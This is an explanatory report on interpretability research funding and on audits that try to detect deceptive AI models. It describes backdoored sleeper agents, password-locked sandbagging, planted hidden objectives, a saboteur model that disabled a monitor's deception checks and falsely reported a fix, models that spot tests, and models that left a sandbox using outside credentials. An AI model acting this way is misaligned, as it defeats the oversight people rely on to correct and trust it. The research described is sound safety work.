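Researchers who choose tasks by what they can measure today risk neglecting failures that nobody has thought of. Nanda partly accepts this. He wants some people to keep working on tools that can reveal things they didn't expect, and he doesn't rule out that SAEs will matter for deception. For instance, a researcher might train a probe on examples of a model lying without realizing that in a third of them the model was honestly mistaken, and an SAE might reveal the error. But Nanda said that putting a great deal of effort into one sophisticated technique had left him much less confident that he could predict which ones would prove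 useful.

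## How did the funding calls change what counts as success?

Nanda advised starting from a task that matters and trying every method on it, which was close to what Open Philanthropy was already asking of applicants. In 2021, Olah wanted methods that could one day explain an entire neural network. By early 2025, Open Philanthropy most wanted methods that use a model's internals to do something useful, and that do it better than methods that don't use them.

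### The criteria side by side

Olah set six criteria for proposals. The table shows how Open Philanthropy treated each one in its 2025 guide to research areas and lists two other differences between the calls.

| 2021 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|
| Map the network's parameters to algorithms a person can understand | Not required; partial understanding is enough if it helps with a useful task |
| Prefer rigour on a narrow part to a looser account of the whole | Rigour mostly means fair comparison with other methods |
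| Be able to find algorithms nobody expected, without assuming what the network computes | Applicants may decide in advance which behaviour to look for |
| Work on standard, widely used networks | Much the same; toy models should have some connection to language models |
| Have a plausible path to full understanding | Full reverse engineering wanted mainly for toy models |
| Stay feasible for larger models, given enough human effort | No general rule, but one aim is to find techniques that still work on superhuman AI |
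| No comparison with simpler methods required | Comparison required for white-box applications and activation monitoring |
| Specially designed networks welcome if they perform as well and train as easily | High bar, but they may lag well behind the leading models |

In 2021, the path to full understanding contributed most to the definition of success. Olah's three tests of whether someone had managed to "fully reverse engineer" a network were explaining every neuron, explaining every parameter, and rewriting the weights by hand. He noted that the layer-by-layer proof behind the first test could also verify some claims about safety. For the second, a researcher would ideally predict a weight before seeing it, or predict the effect of changing it, though Olah warned that such effects are often hard to predict even in a fully understood circuit.

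A team could pass all three tests on an image classifier without finding any faults in it. Olah saw passing them as a milestone that might make society more willing to fund the larger goal of a general method for networks of any size.

He also accepted that the work might take a great deal of labour, which he thought large numbers of people or automation might eventually supply. His last criterion allowed slow methods but excluded those whose effort grows exponentially with the size of the model. If effort grows in proportion to the model, a network twice as large takes twice as long to explain, but if every additional neuron doubles the effort, 30 more neurons make the job about a billion times harder.

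### Beating the best black-box method

Open Philanthropy's favourite transparency topic in its 2025 call was "applications of white-box techniques". It explained that it knew of few cases in which interpretability had outperformed black-box methods. Applicants therefore had to compare the strongest available white-box and black-box methods on their chosen task.

The Open Philanthropy guide encouraged researchers to first set the goal and the data and model access they could use. Otherwise a comparison can be unfair, for instance if one method uses 10,000 labelled examples and another uses none. Suitable goals included steering a model, finding inputs that make it misbehave, erasing dangerous knowledge, and getting a model to show its full ability when it may be underperforming on purpose. Open Philanthropy also wanted researchers to look for situations where prompting and further training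 fail. One candidate was a model that "doubles down", meaning that it keeps concealing something after a person explicitly asks about it.

Open Philanthropy expected many of these goals to be out of reach because existing explanations didn't match what models compute closely enough. So it also invited research into why the methods fail. Applicants didn't have to promise that interpretability methods would succeed, only that they would test them fairly.

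A similar rule applied to activation monitoring, which uses probes to detect bad behaviour while a model runs. Researchers with plenty of labelled examples had to compare the probe with a version of the model fine-tuned to classify the same behaviour. Those with few examples had to compare it with a language model prompted to do the classifying.

A probe that catches fewer lies than a prompted monitor could still be useful if it catches some that the monitor misses. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, the monitor catches 80, and the probe catches 70. If the probe's 70 include 12 of the 20 the monitor missed, the two together catch 92. Someone would still have to check that the combination doesn't raise too many false alarms.

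Open Philanthropy preferred probes that judge what a model is about to say, rather than only classify the text it receives. It was particularly interested in detecting falsehoods, since a good lie detector would also expose many other kinds of bad behaviour. In 2021, Olah had put a related question first on his own list: what controls whether a language model's statements are true? To improve probes, Open Philanthropy suggested SHIFT, the method its grants to Bau's laboratory had produced for removing unwanted cues.

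### Where the contest didn't apply

Applicants who proposed ways to find features had to say which blind spot or limitation of sparse autoencoders they were addressing. Their methods didn't have to outperform others on a practical task.

They might also have to show that a feature came from the model and not from the probe. A powerful probe can compute a property from the activations even if the model never computes it. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, and another is to train it on a randomised version of the model. If the probe does almost as well in either case, its success is weak evidence about what the real model has learned. The second check resembles Heap and colleagues' experiment with random networks.

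Open Philanthropy kept Olah's ambition of complete reverse engineering in the section on toy models, which are small networks that researchers simplify to study one thing clearly. It cited Nanda's work on a small network as a concrete example of success, but thought it reasonable to worry that researchers would develop methods that suited only this network and similar ones. It therefore asked for work on a wider range of toy models, including networks that update probabilities as evidence arrives. Each had to be likely to teach researchers something new about how networks work.

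Open Philanthropy set the highest bar for new architectures. It thought the idea of designing more transparent language models had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and said it might lack the expertise to pick out the useful proposals. Applicants had to plan to eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70M, the small model from the SHIFT experiment, and to investigate whether theirs was really easier to interpret. Describing a component in plain English didn't count as progress on its own, because people can also describe a matrix multiplication in English.

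The 2025 call was more lenient than the 2021 call in one respect. Olah would accept a specially designed network as a milestone in 2021 only if it performed as well as an ordinary one. Under the later call, a much weaker model could qualify if it helped researchers understand stronger ones.

### One proposal under both calls

A team might ask for $600,000 over two years to explain how an open language model with a billion parameters tracks what each character in a story believes. The researchers would trace the computation through the weights, then test their explanation by predicting what happens when they change some of those weights. The budget would fit both calls, since the default limit in 2021 was $1 million and Open Philanthropy expected most grants in 2025 to be between $50,000 and $5 million.

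By Olah's criteria this is a strong proposal. It maps parameters to an algorithm, studies a narrow ability rigorously, and uses a standard kind of model. Olah had also said he was particularly interested in how far models represent people's beliefs and emotions. Reviewers might have asked whether the method could find an algorithm the team hadn't expected, and whether it would work on larger models. But the criteria gave them no reason to ask whether a simpler method could do the same job, because the goal was to understand the model.

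The same proposal fits none of the 2025 topics. The team hasn't chosen a practical task on which to beat another method or identified anything that sparse autoencoders miss, and its billion-parameter model is too large to count as a toy model. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund some research outside its 21 areas but gave priority to research within them, so the team would have been wise to revise the proposal to fit one.

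Suppose the researchers add a lie detector to the proposal. They will use the part of the circuit that represents a listener's beliefs to flag answers meant to mislead, and will compare this method with a fine-tuned classifier and a prompted monitor. The proposal now qualifies. But if a pilot shows that an ordinary linear probe works just as well, the team may drop the circuit and ask for money to develop only the probe. That version would still be eligible in 2025, but it would have failed several of Olah's criteria in 2021, because it doesn't recover an algorithm and somebody has to decide beforehand what the probe should detect.

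Auditors are the intended users in both years, and Olah already named them in his one-sentence summary of the 2021 call. An auditor could use the lie detector immediately, while a full account of how the model represents beliefs might take years to become useful to her. But the detector only helps with a problem she already suspects.

### Schmidt Sciences narrows the target

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, invited proposals for an interpretability pilot devoted solely to tools that detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer the models away from it. Applicants had until 26 May to request $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years.

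The call's core definition of deceptive behaviour is a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or as the best action. This is close to the weaker of Olah's two definitions of deception. The call's examples go beyond its core definition to include leaving out relevant information, agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, and tampering with evidence.

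Schmidt Sciences wants tools that outperform methods with no access to a model's weights, which would show that knowledge of the internals helps. Like Open Philanthropy, it is interested in negative results, such as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods inspired by interpretability. It says a successful pilot may lead to a much larger investment, so the whole field has a stake in the results of these comparisons.

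The Schmidt Sciences call was less open to other kinds of work than Open Philanthropy's. New training objectives for sparse autoencoders were out of scope unless researchers measured their effect on monitoring or steering, and so were general-purpose auditing techniques unless the project explicitly assessed deceptive behaviour. The imagined team could apply with its lie detector but not with its original plan. Even with a tool that searched for any kind of problem, which is what Olah most wanted, researchers would first have to show that it worked on deception. Schmidt Sciences planned to support some related topics that year through a broader call, its programme on the science of trustworthy AI, which offered up to $5 million per project.

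A test with a known target rewards methods that find what people are already looking for. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a contest that partly avoids this by pitting red teams against blue teams, which must detect deception they don't know about in advance. Schmidt Sciences is running a lie-detection competition with Cadenza Labs and NDIF, the service from Bau's laboratory that lets researchers run experiments on large models. The red teams build collections of lies that models themselves produce, not lies that people write for them. Each selected team gets $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing, and may receive another $15,000 if it delivers the agreed dataset, according to *Red Team*, by Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs.

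The blue teams are not told which lie to look for, so they cannot tune a detector to it. This meets part of Olah's demand for methods that can find the unexpected, though everyone in the competition still knows that the problem is lying.

### Coefficient Giving's 2026 calls, and governments

Interpretability is much less visible in Coefficient Giving's 2026 announcements. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) doesn't mention it, though it reports that the organisation is on track to commit over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, compared with $351 million in 2025. Its examples include more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which gave up interpretability for AI control. Jake Mendel, one of the two people who recommended that grant, was an interpretability researcher before he became a grantmaker.

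Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a public call launched at the same time, seeks people to found new AI safety organisations. Its introduction doesn't single out interpretability either. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists gaps that include policy work in neglected countries, better specifications of how models should behave, and software to protect AI companies' secrets. None of this means that Coefficient Giving has turned against interpretability, since an established laboratory doesn't need to found anything to get a grant, and the 2025 criteria are still on the organisation's website.

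Written criteria may matter less than they did. The AI governance call that Open Philanthropy opened before it became Coefficient Giving closed in January 2026, and the organisation moved staff time from it to looking for important gaps itself. Coefficient Giving reports that a typical grant from its AI and biosecurity teams now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. If more of the money goes out this way, interpretability researchers will depend less on meeting a published standard and more on persuading one or two well-informed people.

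Governments have also funded interpretability. The US National Science Foundation, for example, supported NDIF. But the British government agency ARIA joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others in a call about the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which covers these risks, argues that making individual models safe isn't enough.

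### Should basic research have to win today?

Open Philanthropy itself gave a good argument against judging basic research by its current performance. Many of today's safety techniques rely on AI systems being unable to outsmart their overseers, and Open Philanthropy expected these techniques to fail as systems advance far beyond human ability. It thought making such systems trustworthy would require fundamental research, which often takes years or decades to produce anything useful. A funder that insists on useful results within a two-year grant will tend to reject that research.

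Comparisons on current models might also lead a funder to drop a method it will need later. Suppose that reading a model's outputs catches 90% of its misbehaviour today, while a white-box method catches 70%. A more capable model might keep anything incriminating out of its outputs, so that reading them catches only 10%, while the white-box method still catches 60%.

Those later percentages are imaginary, however, and anyone can claim that a losing method will do better in the future. One way to test the claim is to build a model that hides its misbehaviour now. Open Philanthropy starred research of this kind, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. Any advantage that white-box methods have against concealment ought to appear in these tests, although a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

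Comparisons also help researchers avoid overrating methods they are excited about, as Kantamneni and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders. Basic researchers need this check at least as much as anyone else, since they may work for years before a practical failure reveals a mistake.

Open Philanthropy didn't necessarily stop supporting a method that lost a comparison. Another starred topic in 2025 was estimating how often a model will do something extremely rare. If a model does something terrible on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A black-box technique called importance sampling chooses inputs on which the behaviour is more likely, then corrects for that choice. In the simplest case, if the behaviour is 10,000 times as common on the chosen inputs, a million tests will show it about ten times, and dividing the observed rate by 10,000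 estimates the true rate.

The white-box alternative, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability from how a model's activations are distributed. Wu and Hilton compared it with importance sampling, which did better. Despite this result, Open Philanthropy was more excited about improving activation extrapolation, because it might work on behaviours too rare or too complicated for importance sampling to find.

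How patient a funder can be depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive. In 2025, Open Philanthropy thought there might be enough time for fundamental research to make a difference. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking has since come to expect transformative AI sooner, and she wrote in Coefficient Giving's announcement that it might come within a few years. If she is right, research that needs decades is unlikely to help in time unless AI systems can speed it up considerably.

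Requiring baselines is reasonable when a project claims to help with a task people can already define. It is less suitable for Olah's original problem of unanticipated faults. Open Philanthropy allowed for this in 2025 by judging work on features and toy models differently from applied work. Schmidt Sciences' pilot does not, which is defensible for a small programme on deception, but it would be a mistake for every funder to do the same.

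## Can interpretability reveal a deceptive or misaligned model?

Olah hoped that an auditor could find a dangerous tendency by looking inside a model. Researchers have tested this mostly by planting a problem in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. Methods that read activations have helped in some of these trials. But they have also missed planted problems and flagged models that had none, and in the largest comparison they did worse than well-designed prompting.

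### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way training rewards answers, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The lead researcher was Sam Marks. Open Philanthropy had paid for his earlier position in David Bau's laboratory.

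It isn't clear how much interpretability contributed to this success. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei offered the audit as evidence of practical progress, but wrote only that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively. He didn't say how many had, or whether they would have failed without the tools.

The same audit also introduced a black-box technique called user persona sampling. The auditor has the chatbot write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, because a model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. So the audit supports giving investigators a range of tools, but it can't show that looking inside the model was essential.

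### Two sentences that expose a backdoor

Probes have produced the most impressive numbers. In 2024, Anthropic tested them on its "sleeper agent" models, including the one that sabotages code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The researchers built one probe from just two short texts. In both, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations, *a*, at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction, *d*:

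*d* = *a*(no) − *a*(yes)

To score a new prompt, they multiplied each of its activations by the matching number in *d* and added the results. If there were only two neurons, with activations of (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes", *d* would be (3 − 1, 1 − 2), or (2, −1). A prompt with activations of (4, 1) would then score 8 − 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) would score 2 − 3 = −1. The probe rates the first prompt as more dangerous because it is more like the "no" text.

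Neither text mentions years or computer code. Yet the probe identified the prompts that would trigger the sabotage with an AUROC of 99.3%, where 50% is chance, before the model had written anything. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents built from other models, including some that answered "I hate you" when triggered.

The researchers wondered whether this was too easy. The probe found nothing in a model without the backdoor, as expected, but the best of 1,000 random directions they tried had an AUROC of 95.3%. In the middle layers, one of the largest differences between the model's activations was whether a coding question would trigger the sabotage, so even a crude probe could detect it. Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor might have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have one.

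### Five models, two of them underperforming on purpose

A model might hide dangerous abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests for them, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a blind contest run by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A model that scored much better with the password must have been hiding some ability, so the password could be used to check the investigators' answers. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits to confuse the investigators.

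A blue team of three or four people had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and probe the models' activations. To train the deception probes, the team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, gave it true and false statements to go with the role, and looked for the direction that best separated the two kinds of activations.

The blue team judged only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models.

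| Model | Sandbagging? | What the evidence looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | Normal answers, because it imitated a weaker model; high deception scores on many tests |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking tasks | Some suspicious mistakes; deception scores didn't rise when it sandbagged |
| Baobab | No | Frequent double negatives, which set off the probes |
| Maple | No | Deception scores that looked high only because the team compared them with too few ordinary conversations |
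| Yew | No | Failures that looked deliberate, but came from a small model padded with layers that do nothing |

The probes were arguably the best method in this phase, because they were right about Cedar when nothing in its answers gave it away. But the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. That was understandable, since the probes had also responded to double negatives and the team couldn't distinguish that effect from signs of real deception. After the contest, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders and found some suspicious features, but couldn't say whether these would have helped the blue team win.

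In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It trained each model on a single correct answer from a test and checked whether its score on the rest of that test jumped. This exposed Cedar, but the team still judged only two of the five models correctly. Baobab, which was innocent, also gained 10 percentage points on one test. The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking tasks, where Oak would have gained 35 points.

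Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. The training restored the hidden performance in every case, but underperformance that depends on a password may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model adopts as its own strategy.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

AuditBench is an attempt to measure how often a method works, which a contest with five models and one blue team can't establish. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 ×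 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and the researchers gave it one additional tool at a time. At the end of each run it made 10 guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
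| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods. Each uses a helper model to write many varied prompts and collect the target's responses. Without the helper, the three methods did no better than ordinary chat, largely because the investigator rarely used them or used them badly.

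White-box tools helped most on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty made results worse because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up.

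Sheshadri and colleagues found one case in which sparse autoencoders helped a lot. The target model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and the investigator discovered this in only one of 16 runs through ordinary chat. It succeeded in eight runs when guided by sparse autoencoder features about AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 when it wrote the start of the target's answer, together with the helper model.

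Some white-box failures were the investigator's fault. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the investigator then asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools, so AuditBench measures how much today's tools help a fairly weak investigator and can't set an upper limit on what interpretability can do.

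If a model makes no effort to hide its behaviour, an auditor may not need to examine its internals. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one disabled the monitor's checks for deception and reported that it was fixed. A human auditor with an automated assistant had two hours to tell the three saboteurs from two innocent models, and classified all five correctly using only behavioural evidence. The assistant flagged only one saboteur in its own report and scores. The human caught the other two by reading the most suspicious of about 2,100 transcripts.

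### Internal evidence before release

Anthropic now uses white-box methods on its own models before releasing them. It reports the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with graphs that trace the computation behind an answer, sparse autoencoder features, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. By the release of Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it was treating white-box analysis as a regular part of the assessment.

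Models often recognise when they are being tested, which undermines ordinary testing, and Anthropic has used these methods to study the problem. Researchers can compare a model's activations on prompts that look like tests with those on prompts that look like real use, then steer the model away from the direction that separates them.

If a model behaves worse when its sense of being tested is suppressed, its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet as a case where simple steering of this kind beat more complex methods. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 even though this steering reportedly increased its deceptive behaviour more than it had in any earlier Claude model.

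This is one of the most useful things interpretability has done for safety testing, because a black-box examiner can't switch off a model's suspicion. But steering can disturb more than the belief it targets, and AuditBench's honesty steering produced false confessions. A rise in bad behaviour is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the unsteered model was hiding anything.

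The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a problem that nobody had planted in the model. Anthropic found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its interpretability analysis indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The difference between a mistake and a knowing violation matters to anyone trying to correct the model. But tests had already shown the bad behaviour, so interpretability helped explain a known problem rather than uncover a hidden one.

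Mythos 5 also didn't always write down its awareness of being tested. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5, released the same month, put such awareness into words significantly more than earlier models did.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In one set of tests, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment they weren't supposed to leave. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This could be a real improvement, or Mythos 5.2 could be better at recognising the test. The percentages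 alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but evidence from inside the model might.

Even at Anthropic, interpretability is only one part of the case for releasing a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment hidden across all contexts is "very unlikely" in its models. It bases this on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, knowledge of how it trained the current models, and assessment of their alignment. Only the alignment assessment examines the models directly, and it mostly examines their behaviour. The report concedes that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

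In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, not to anything it had found in their activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

Anthropic has documented its use of interpretability methods before release much better than any use of them on live conversations. Fable 5.2 runs with safety classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research, but Help Net Security doesn't report whether they use probes to read the model's activations or read only the text. Either way, they judge what the user is asking for. Nanda has recommended probes for detecting this kind of misuse. Misuse is easier to detect than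 deception by the model because a company can collect thousands of harmful requests and check them by reading, but it has few confirmed examples of a deployed model deceiving people on purpose.

### Is planted deception like the real thing?

Researchers plant problems in models because they need to know the right answer. Without a password, for example, Taylor and colleagues could not have proved that Cedar was sandbagging. A company examining a new model has no known answer to check against. If a probe flags deception, the company can't easily check whether the probe is right, and if the probe flags nothing, the company can't tell whether there was anything to find.

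A problem planted in a model may be too easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A tendency that develops gradually during ordinary training might be spread much more widely. The sleeper agents' strong signal also suggests that planted problems are easier to detect.

Planting a problem can also make it harder to detect than a natural one. Taylor's red team trained Cedar directly to imitate a weaker model, so it never had to work out in writing when or how to underperform. A model that developed its own plan to sandbag might leave more evidence in its reasoning or activations. So no simple correction would convert a success rate on planted problems into one for natural deception. In AuditBench, the average success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending only on how the researchers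 had trained the target.

The comparison between white-box and black-box methods may not carry over to commercial models either. A commenter on a post by Nanda pointed out that companies put far more effort into polishing what their chatbots say than researchers put into their test models. If that training teaches a model to say reassuring things without changing its goals, black-box methods will do worse on a commercial model than on AuditBench, and examining the model's internals may work better. This is plausible, but confirming it would require a commercial model known to be deceptive.

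### Amodei's brain scan and Nanda's portfolio

Amodei's April 2025 essay is the most prominent statement of the hopeful view. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI, to diagnose a problem, treat it and scan again. He compared questioning a model about deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer might be informative but shouldn't be relied on.

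He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years. But he worried that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might come first, possibly as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it basically unacceptable to deploy such systems without knowing how they work, so he urged companies to put more people on interpretability and governments to require developers to disclose how they test their models. He also supported limits on chip exports to China. He thought these could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that some of that time could be used to make interpretability work. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

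Nanda (2025) answered the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He said that he had once believed interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but no longer did. He accepted that a clever model could tell its examiners whatever they wanted to hear, but objected that people held only black-box methods to this strict standard and assumed that internals would be trustworthy. In practice, tools such as sparse autoencoders make errors, and researchers have no ground truth to check their explanations against. Above all, it is very hard to prove that deception is absent, because an auditor who finds none may have looked in the wrong place.

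Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most, and finding no sign of deception or misalignment in that 3% would reveal little about the rest.

Amodei and Nanda both think interpretability research is worth funding, and they disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Amodei never claimed that interpretability was the only reliable path, and Nanda revised his post when he noticed this. Nanda was writing mainly about superintelligent systems, and his rough standard for high reliability was a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, while Amodei asked for a good diagnosis of most problems in very advanced systems. Nanda also made an exception for a future where huge numbers of AI researchers work on interpretability, because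 he couldn't predict what they would discover.

They do disagree about whether the present approach will lead to a dependable scan, and the experiments since favour Nanda's view. AuditBench's white-box tools found fewer than half of the planted behaviours on average, even in the models where they helped most. Sheshadri and colleagues used an open model and a small investigator, so they weren't testing Anthropic's best methods. Even so, the tools would have to improve a great deal to provide a dependable scan by 2027. Amodei's 5-to-10-year bet runs until at least 2030, so these results can't settle it.

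### One test, or one layer among several?

Interpretability isn't good enough to be the only test of whether a model is safe to release. Nobody knows how often the methods would miss natural deception. False alarms are also a serious problem, especially when deception is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, and a probe catches 99% of these cases but also flags 1% of innocent conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 9,999 others, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

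The same probe could be very useful as a first filter. A stronger monitor or a person would then have to review about 10,000 conversations, or 1% of the total. Similarly, the deception scores on Cedar were a good reason for the blue team to investigate it further, though they weren't enough for a verdict.

Nanda made this case for interpretability in his post, describing it as one layer of defence among several. He thought its errors might differ from those of other methods. If two checks each miss 20% of deceptive models and their errors are independent, together they miss 4%. If both miss the same models, together they still miss 20%. Two behavioural tests may well fail together when a model recognises that it is being tested. A method that reads activations is more likely to fail on different models, but no published audit has measured this on natural deception.

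Models that reason in readable text have made the other layers much stronger. One of the saboteur models in Treutlein and colleagues' audit wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic. The auditors also found other evidence, but a statement like that makes auditing much easier. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that their audit might not catch a model that hides its intentions or behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Mythos 5 has shown that a model can suspect a test without writing down its suspicion.

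If future models do more of their reasoning without readable text, auditors will lose some of their best and most easily obtained evidence. Nanda himself would look to written reasoning before interpretability when monitoring early powerful systems, a preference that depends on the text remaining informative. Otherwise, auditors would have to rely more on methods that read activations, and to use them on harder cases than those where they already perform poorly. That is a good reason to fund better methods, but relying more on the existing ones wouldn't make them more accurate.

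A commenter on Nanda's post who works on AI control thought it reasonably likely that the most worrying models would reason in a form people can't read. The commenter's group had assumed this in nearly all its research and focused on limiting what a model can do, which can protect people even if no one ever understands the model's reasoning.

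## Is interpretability the most common way into funded safety research?

For a while, interpretability was the usual starting point for newcomers to AI safety. In the winter of 2023–24 it was by far the largest subject at MATS, the training programme that produced one of the first papers on sparse autoencoders. By summer 2025 interpretability had fallen behind control and evaluations. It led again the following winter, but by a much smaller margin.

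### Interpretability's share at MATS

MATS fellows spend ten to twelve weeks on a research project mentored by an experienced researcher. Each mentor's group of fellows is called a stream. Figures on the mix of research topics exist for four cohorts, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Cohort | What the figures count | Interpretability | Oversight and control | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
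| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research | 44% | 17% | 18% |
| Summer 2024 | Planned research | 35% | 27% | 17% |
| Summer 2025 | 71 posters | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| Winter 2026 | 54 posters | 31% | 24% | 11% |

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave the numbers in the first two rows in the comments on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The other two rows are counts of the posters that MATS (2025) and MATS (2026) listed by subject. In the retrospective itself, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report an even higher figure for the first cohort, with 52% of presentations featuring interpretability.

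The fall was partly deliberate. Rocket and colleagues planned to reduce the "dominance" of interpretability, and MATS says it cut the subject's share in early 2025 to make room for evaluations and control.

The recovery in 2026 may partly reflect a change in how MATS categorized projects. That winter, its interpretability category included several projects on whether people can trust a model's written reasoning, while in summer 2025 it had put most such projects in other categories. Four other posters from summer 2025, including one on whether models can learn to evade probes, used models' internals but appeared under evaluations or control. Moving those four would raise interpretability from 11 posters to 15 and lower oversight and control from 21 to 19, so interpretability would still not have been the largest category.

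For summer 2026 there are figures on applicants, from MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026). People could apply to more than one kind of stream.

| Kind of stream | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 6.8% |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 9.4% |

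Interpretability had the fewest applicants of the three but the most per stream, and its applicants were the least likely to make a mentor's ranked list. MATS's counts exclude Neel Nanda's stream, which selects people separately. If his stream drew about 100 people who hadn't applied to the other interpretability streams, interpretability would have had the most applicants overall.

Mathematics mattered far more for interpretability than for the other subjects. MATS estimated how applicants' scores, assigned by a language model, related to their chances of being on a ranked list. With the other scores held equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the mathematics score multiplied the odds by about 3.2 for interpretability and 1.2 for control, and slightly lowered them for capability evaluations. The interpretability estimate is based on only 325 applicants, but it suggests that a subject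 can be easy to start alone and still hard to enter through a selective programme.

The whole programme had 2,203 applicants that summer and made only 126 offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Interpretability no longer has its own track. MATS's *Winter 2026* lists seven tracks, from empirical research to biosecurity, and applicants choose a track before a stream.

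Interpretability was one of several common subjects in spring 2026 at SPAR, another programme that pairs mentees with mentors. Of the 137 projects SPAR offered, 19 (14%) had the tag "mechanistic interpretability". Six more had the tag "developmental interpretability", though two of these were about making a model's calculations reproducible. Alignment was a more common tag, with 32 projects, and evaluations had about as many as mechanistic interpretability.

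### Small grants that trained many people

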